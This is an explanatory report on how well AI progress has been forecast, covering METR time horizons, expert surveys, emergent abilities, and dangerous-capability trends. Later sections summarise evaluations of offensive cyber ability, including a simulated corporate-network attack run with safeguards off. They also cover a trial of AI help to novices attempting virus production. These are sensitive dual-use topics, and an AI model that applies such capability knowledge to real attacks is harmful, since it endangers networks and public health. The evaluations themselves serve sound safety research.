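Another reply is that staff hand over harder work as agents improve, which hides some of the improvement. Users have become more ambitious. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026 more than 70% of users asked its coding agent, Codex, for something that would take a person over an hour. But OpenAI's success rates compare tasks of similar length, so a shift to longer tasks doesn't lower them. The change in delegated work would lower them only if staff handed over harder tasks of the same length.

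Changes in which tasks staff delegate can also make agents look better than they are. OpenAI warned that such changes may explain part of the rise in success rates, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Monitoring, which agents do well, was among the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August. Suppose staff delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and writing code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring rises from 30% to 50% of the tasks, overall success rises from 41% to 52% even if the agents don't improve. Without figures for how the mix of tasks changed within each length group, it is unclear whether this reply strengthens or weakens Naam's case.

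The strongest reply is that OpenAI and METR may be measuring different kinds of workers. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam accepts an estimate that an expert who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to such experts, a task it puts at 16 minutes could be a 160-minute task on METR's scale, and the 33-fold gap would shrink to 3.3-fold. If experts are five times faster, the gap would be 6.6-fold. The difference between experts and newcomers could therefore explain most of the gap, but it cannot explain slower growth unless that difference is changing.

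### How long a gap delays a forecast

If work inside companies follows the benchmark trend at a constant distance, the gap only delays the forecast:

delay = log₂(gap) × doubling time

A 33-fold gap equals log₂ 33 ≈ 5.0 doublings. The table shows the delay for several gaps at the three doubling times that METR has estimated for different periods.

| Gap | Doublings | Delay at 7 months | Delay at 131 days | Delay at 89 days |
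|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.7 | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 23 months | 14 months | 10 months |
| 33-fold | 5.0 | 35 months | 22 months | 15 months |
| 100-fold | 6.6 | 47 months | 29 months | 19 months |

Even the largest of these gaps would move a forecast by less than four years. For example, someone who expects AI to do month-long projects in 2028 would move that date to the early 2030s at the latest.

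A widening gap matters far more than a constant one. Getting from 16 minutes to 160 hours, about a month of work, takes 9.2 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, this would take 3.3 years. It would take 3.8 years at the five-month doubling time of OpenAI's 50% horizon, and more than 14 years at the 19-month doubling time of the 80% horizon. Naam's claim about growth therefore matters more than his 33-fold gap, but it rests on only a few months of data, and a small change in one success rate would remove most of the slowdown.

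The gap between task length on benchmarks and in work inside AI companies may widen somewhat. METR (2026) acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Models should progress faster on such tasks than on work that wasn't selected this way.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

Even when an agent can do a task, using it may not save an expert any time. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Most of the developers used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

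Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark. The developers knew their projects well and had high standards for the code, so they gained less from a model's help and had to spend time checking and correcting its work.

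METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so both included zero effect.

These estimates are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 20%. If developers hold back 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving is only 12.5%. Some developers also ran several agents at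 once, which made it hard to measure the time they spent on each task. METR concluded that the results were weak evidence of the size of the effect and began redesigning the study.

METR's first trial, in 2025, is also a reason for caution about surveys. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This shows that they value the agents highly, but the developers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

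### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

A forecaster can extrapolate from success rates of 23% and 46%. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often reliable for the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence, but misleading for tasks that it cannot do at all. If models score zero on a task year after year, a line through their scores stays at zero, even if a new method is about to make the task possible.

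Erdil cites past forecasters, who kept expecting better versions of the AI they knew. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do omitted programming, mathematics and image generation. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started with a finding that language models could affect 20% of tasks in the United States, weighted by wages, and assumed that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those. That leaves 4.6% of tasks, and a cost saving of about 15% on each raises productivity by roughly 0.8%. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for somewhat better language models, but it leaves out everything else AI might learn to do in the meantime.

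Open-ended research is a current example of a task on which AI agents' success rate is near zero. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing resources and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' two attempts and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive ideas but abandoned them after tests on poor or synthetic data, and they left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Two cases cannot show a trend in either direction, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach.

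For such tasks, Erdil proposes reasoning from the resources a brain needs. He argues that developers already have enough computation and data to match a brain on most tasks, and lack only a good enough algorithm. He estimates that finding one will take somewhere between the computation developers have already spent, perhaps 10^30 operations, and an upper limit of 10^45 for evolution. He treats every order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. If cumulative computation grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

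The 20% figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, so it is no better supported than Cotra's biological anchors. Erdil's argument is more useful for predicting which abilities will come first. He expects AI to master scientific reasoning before perception and movement, because evolution has given people very efficient algorithms for the latter two. METR's later measurements fit this order, with time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software or mathematics. But AI was already better at mathematics than at handling physical objects when Erdil wrote, so one could have predicted the same order by extrapolation.

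## Forecasts made in 2024 to 2026 and how they scored

Between late 2024 and early 2026, several groups published numerical forecasts of AI progress that anyone can now check. Some forecasters extended a trend, while others judged how hard a task looked or how a company would behave. Earlier research gave some reason to expect the trend-followers to do better. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which experts predicted political outcomes less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did.

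### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around December 2024, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. The table gives their median forecasts and the outcomes, as Epoch AI reported them. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which sharply raised two of the starting values.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
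|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

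On RE-Bench, the code that the model starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, but the FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck, because two groups' errors offset each other. The median among people who answered before o3 was about 30 points too low, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, o3's score of 24% had already passed the earlier group's median, a year early.

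Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench. From the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI guesses that some people ignored the existing trend and argued from how hard the tasks seemed. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to their models' hacking skills.

Following the trend also produced inaccurate revenue forecasts. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, starting from an outdated figure that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Tripling even the actual total at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

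Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. An average of 81% of the ranges contained the outcome on the five benchmarks, which is close to ideal, but only 58% did on revenue.

### OpenAI's risk levels

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from its models in four areas. Under its 2023 safety framework, the company rated the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical.

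| Area | Increase | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

A common way to grade such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. For the three areas with an outcome, the median forecasts score

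(0.35² + 0.40² + 0.70²) / 3 = 0.26

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better.

Most of the penalty comes from the 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A model could reach the high rating by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving someone with only basic training enough help to create a threat. Many forecasters explained why they thought new kinds of threat were unlikely, but they underestimated how much models would help non-experts. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met the second condition. Forecasters had little to extrapolate from, because a four-level rating rarely changes and the company itself decides it.

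Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected the share to rise from about 0.4% to 2%, but it was about 0.6%.

### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited a broader panel of 339 experts from AI research, industry, economics and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Members of the public answer the same questions, as do "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests.

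In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more. Todd, who joined the panel that August, forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. In his October 2026 scorecard, he reports best scores of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

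The panel also underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

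If 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, the long-run rate, it becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December, the same as the expert median. If it doubles every 131 days, the faster rate that METR measured from 2023, it becomes 5.8 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six. Whatever the experts' reasoning, their median implied a return to the long-run rate, while Todd's forecast implied that the faster rate would continue.

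Revenue again grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may be too high.

Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. These leaders have the advantage of seeing their own models before the public does.

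### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but she soon replaced this with a guess of more than 100 hours. She explains the first figure on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up.

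The result depends heavily on which years the trend covers. On METR's original tasks, horizons doubled every 165 days measured from 2023 and every 109 days measured from 2024. Cotra's method gives 26 hours at the first rate and 62 hours at the second. She could have come much closer to her later estimate by fitting the same exponential curve to more recent data.

The forecast may be impossible to score exactly. METR's collection had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra also doubts that very long horizons will mean much, because a team can divide a month-long project into parts in a way that isn't useful for an hour of debugging. If AI agents could divide work perfectly, a horizon of about 80 hours might be enough for a project of any size. She doubts they will manage this fully, because splitting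 up a large project is itself difficult.

Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and it could probably make a simple visual novel. She was unsure whether it could organise a child's birthday party, and it was clearly far from organising a wedding. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

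### The pace of AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote, by comparing the actual pace of events with the predicted pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the actual pace at about 65% of the predicted one, which they revised to about 75% in July. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated 70% to 90% in August. At a constant pace in that range, an event that the scenario places 24 months after its April 2025 publication would take 27 to 34 months, and so happen between July 2027 and February 2028.

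The single figure depends on how the authors combine their predictions. In February, averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Accuracy also varied widely between parts of the scenario. The authors predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score by then was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizons kept pace with the curve the authors had intended to publish, but grew at only 66% of the pace of the curve they published by mistake.

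By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought one part of the scenario was ahead of schedule. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they inferred from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The scenario had placed that speedup five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November.

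Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's model relies on judgement as well as trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they explain that Kokotajlo had thought automating coding would require an 80% time horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the forecast date for automated coding forward by about six months.

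Other long records suggest that technology is easier to predict than its effects on society. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a scenario for the years to 2026, which he discusses with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He correctly expected developers in 2025 to focus on having models work longer before answering, but he overestimated AI propaganda and how quickly chip factories would be built. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own yearly predictions and counts 33 as fully correct. Its predictions were more accurate on research and industry than on geopolitics and investment, and they more often missed on timing than on direction.

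### The missed forecasts for mathematics

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize standard. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, although formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

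Murphy and colleagues' panel was less pessimistic but still far off. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, and about a 20% chance by 2030. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, expected faster progress, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

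The superforecaster Dan Mayland explained his forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He noted that the problems had been open for roughly 100 years on average and that mathematicians had solved only one. He did not know how much benchmark scores mattered. The largest influence on his forecast was Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from a solution. Mayland gave a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median.

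The panel's official scores may not show the miss. The Clay Institute accepts a solution no sooner than two years after publication, so a solution published in September 2026 can't count before September 2028. Mayland gave only 2% for the end of 2027 because of this rule, and he will probably score well on that question. Todd's 7% will probably score well too, although he calls it "woefully off".

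Existing trends could have given some warning. In January 2026, the Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 154 and was rising by 15.5 points a year. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra therefore forecast 169 for the end of the year, which she calculated corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath. AI reached 94%, so her forecast was much closer than Todd's 32%, though she had five more months of data. But in the same post, she gave AI only about a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

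The formula behind the index helps to explain how she could be nearly right about the benchmark and still underestimate new mathematics. Suppose that ability rises in equal steps of one unit, and that open problems are three units harder than the questions on a benchmark. With a slope of 1, the formula gives these results:

| Steps | Benchmark score | Open problems solved, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
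| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 1 | 5% | 2 |
| 2 | 12% | 7 |
| 3 | 27% | 18 |
| 4 | 50% | 47 |
| 5 | 73% | 119 |
| 6 | 88% | 269 |

Each step is the same size, but the first adds three percentage points to the benchmark score and the fourth adds 23. AI solves almost no open problems for several steps, then solves hundreds. To predict this, a forecaster would need to know how much harder the open problems are than the benchmark questions. If the difference were six units instead of three, AI would have solved only 18 open problems after six steps. Nobody could measure the difference while AI was solving almost none of them. Todd had suspected that it might be large, because finding a new idea could be much harder than answering a difficult question whose answer is known.

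Even the FrontierMath trend was hard to extrapolate, because the forecast depended heavily on the starting score. The natural logarithm of score / (1 − score) turns the formula's S-curve into a straight line. On this scale, a line from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later reaches 91% by September 2026. A line that starts instead from the 24% announced for o3 in December 2024 reaches only 55%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that existing models had solved 57% of the problems between them, and estimated that repeated attempts would not get them to 70%. The estimate applied only to those models, and newer ones soon exceeded it.

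Forecasters had made a similar mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. A forum post, *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation*, argued afterwards that METR's trend had implied this result. Commenters replied that people can easily adjust such a calculation once they know the answer, and that a trend in software tasks need not apply to olympiad problems.

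### Few questions and one fast period

The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey provide much less evidence than five independent tests would, because their scores tend to rise together. If forecast errors had a correlation of 0.8 across benchmarks, the five would count as only 1.2 independent ones. Having 421 forecasters does not solve this, because they were all predicting the same year. The results also provide little evidence about longer-range forecasts, because respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected this later.

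AI progress has also been unusually fast since 2024, so forecasters who followed the latest data scored well. But people had underestimated AI before then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions they had answered in 2022, and that both groups underestimated AI progress. Planned Obsolescence reports that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. All these forecasts come from one long boom, so they do not show how well recent trends would predict progress in a slowdown, such as the one that forecasters of solar installations failed to anticipate.

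AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were still too low on Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, although such a group might be expected to overestimate progress. Selection may matter more for the individual scorecards, because Todd, Cotra and the *AI 2027* team all chose to grade themselves in public, and people with worse records have less reason to do so.

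The choice of questions also favours fast progress. Cotra acknowledges that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Developers compete openly on SWE-bench Verified, so its scores were likely to rise. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by 2026, but they could have got that right by predicting no change.

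## Biology and cybersecurity: whether general gains predict dangerous abilities

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping a novice produce a virus. Governments and AI developers want to know whether they can use a steady rise in general ability to predict when such abilities will appear. Some of the best evidence comes from cybersecurity and biology, and it supports different conclusions in the two fields.

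### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins the whole task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^50, which is about 0.5% when p is 90% and about 60% when p is 99%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only nine percentage points, even though the model had gone from almost always failing the whole task to completing it more often than not.

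An average over many tasks can hide such changes, because tasks of different lengths become feasible at different times. In the table, the chance of a mistake on each step halves from one row to the next, and the last column averages the success rates on four tasks.

| Error per step | 2 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 250 steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 0.5% | 0% | 29% |
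| 5% | 90% | 60% | 8% | 0% | 39% |
| 2.5% | 95% | 78% | 28% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1.25% | 98% | 88% | 53% | 4% | 61% |
| 0.63% | 99% | 94% | 73% | 21% | 72% |
| 0.31% | 99% | 97% | 86% | 46% | 82% |

The average rises by 10 or 11 points from one row to the next, so a straight line would predict it well. Success on the longest task stays below 1% for three rows, then climbs to 46% over the next three. A forecaster who saw only the average could not tell when that climb would begin.

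The choice of measure also affects whether progress seems to be slowing. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the error rate can't fall below zero, while the length of task a model can finish has no upper limit. Each halving of the error rate roughly doubles that length, so steady progress looks like a flattening curve on a chart of error rate and exponential growth on a chart of task length.

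The formula assumes that reliability stays constant throughout a task and that models never correct a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) acknowledge both simplifications in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. When they had models keep a running total over many turns, accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Seeing earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering. Real success rates can therefore be lower or higher than the formula gives.

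### The dispute over emergent abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly with scale, while particular abilities can appear suddenly. They compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day's conditions. As an example of a sudden gain, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, a version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. The researchers warned that harmful abilities might also appear suddenly.

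Other researchers named such jumps "emergent abilities". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a mirage caused by how researchers score the tests. On the addition test, for example, an answer counts only if every digit is right. If answers have three digits and errors are independent, the three scores correspond to getting less than 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. That is still a steep rise, but researchers could have anticipated it from the smaller models.

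Later studies suggest that scoring is only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which can change gradually, and still found that performance improved only after the loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point for training, and found that their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. Chance may therefore affect which model gains an ability first.

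The dispute matters less for safety than it may seem. An attacker needs the whole task to succeed, so a smooth underlying score helps a forecaster only if somebody has measured it and knows how it relates to success on the whole task.

The relationship between a model's general gains and its performance on specific tasks is often irregular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language-model tasks and found that, as loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the others it got worse, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. Scores on one test of common-sense reasoning improved smoothly in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's.

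Stanford researchers van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have since found a way to make forecasts from models that score near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, they gave models hints, such as part of a worked solution. Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, and a larger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers could therefore fit one curve to both hint size and model size, and use it to predict a large model's accuracy without a hint.

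One test used only models trained with up to 10^20 operations to predict the mathematics score of a model trained with 1,000 times as many. The prediction was within three points of the actual score of 25.9%, while a standard forecast was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

This is good evidence that some abilities are predictable before they appear. But the main results leave out cases in which every model in a family scored zero, so they give little indication of how often the method would predict an ability that never appears. The method also requires models that differ only in size, but developers often change how they train models between generations. The researchers did not test it on dangerous abilities.

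### Trends in offensive cyber ability

For cybersecurity, researchers can measure the dangerous ability directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which usually require more than ten years of experience.

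Several groups have applied METR's time-horizon method to cyber tasks. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, reports results from five benchmarks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a 2026 study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's own estimates and a rate it calculated for METR's software tasks.

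| Measurement | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| AI Security Institute, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 (from late 2024) | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, from 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, from 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR software tasks, from late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

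Cyber ability has recently grown about as fast as software ability, and its growth sped up around the same time as growth in general indexes. The institute has suggested that cyber skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). This is plausible because hacking and programming require many of the same skills. If so, a general index would give a reasonable idea of how fast cyber ability is growing.

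It would help less with estimating the level of ability, since even direct measurements of that disagree. Peters put the best models' 50% time horizon at six minutes in June 2025, while the institute put it at over an hour by mid-2025. With a doubling time of five months, a tenfold difference amounts to almost 17 months of progress. Any forecast of when models will reach a particular level has to allow for that difference as well as for uncertainty about the growth rate.

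The growth rate is also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on the institute's tasks. A year of growth would raise that to 45 minutes at the November rate or 94 minutes at the February rate. Two models released that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. The institute could no longer measure them well, because only six of its tasks took people eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon.

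### The Zero Energy test

The institute therefore built harder tests, which simulate attacks on whole company networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that both newer models succeeded in every run that went to completion, 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

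The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said it had expected the test to remain a challenge for much longer, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. The Romanian site CursDeGuvernare reports that cyber progress in 2026 had outpaced the institute's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey also underestimated progress on Cybench, another cyber test.

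Gradual improvement on every step does not easily explain such a sharp change. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol really had a 20% chance of success and the newer models had an 80% chance. Under the formula for tasks with many steps, the error rate per step would have to fall to about a seventh of its earlier level, which is nearly three halvings in a short time. A simpler explanation is that the test required something the older model could not do at all. The institute saw both Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in earlier tests. If these abilities made the difference, the change would have been hard to predict from an average of other skills.

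The result is a limited measure of real attacks. A setup error gave the models more access to the network than the institute intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and nobody was defending the network. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He added that the simulated network might still be more secure than many real ones.

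The Jakarta Post reports that the institute sees no evidence that the acceleration in cyber ability will slow. That is weak support for a forecast, because such evidence would also be missing just before many slowdowns. The institute was more cautious in its analysis of time horizons, where it wrote that the evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

The spread of an existing ability is somewhat easier to forecast than the arrival of a new one. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, did about as well on the institute's shorter cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier. Fakti.bg reports that the institute thinks downloadable models could match the Astra models' cyber abilities in 2027. However, the four-month lag on shorter tasks may not apply to tasks involving whole networks.

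### Biology scores and laboratory work

The best AI models also outscore experts on two kinds of biology questions. People with PhDs scored 38% on the institute's open-ended biology questions, and by late 2025 the best model scored up to about 61%. On questions about fixing failed experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%.

Models can also help novices with written work. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, this would mean a 54% success rate with AI.

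Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could also do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

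The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, actual result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells only, actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

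Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only nine people completing the core tasks, the trial had just a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on individual tasks, but not against a modest one.

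The models' high test scores did not lead to more help for novices, partly because novices often couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. Models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People with more practice could probably do more with AI than the trial showed. But participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, so the real task would be harder.

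Forecasters expected too much from AI in this trial, but Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help.

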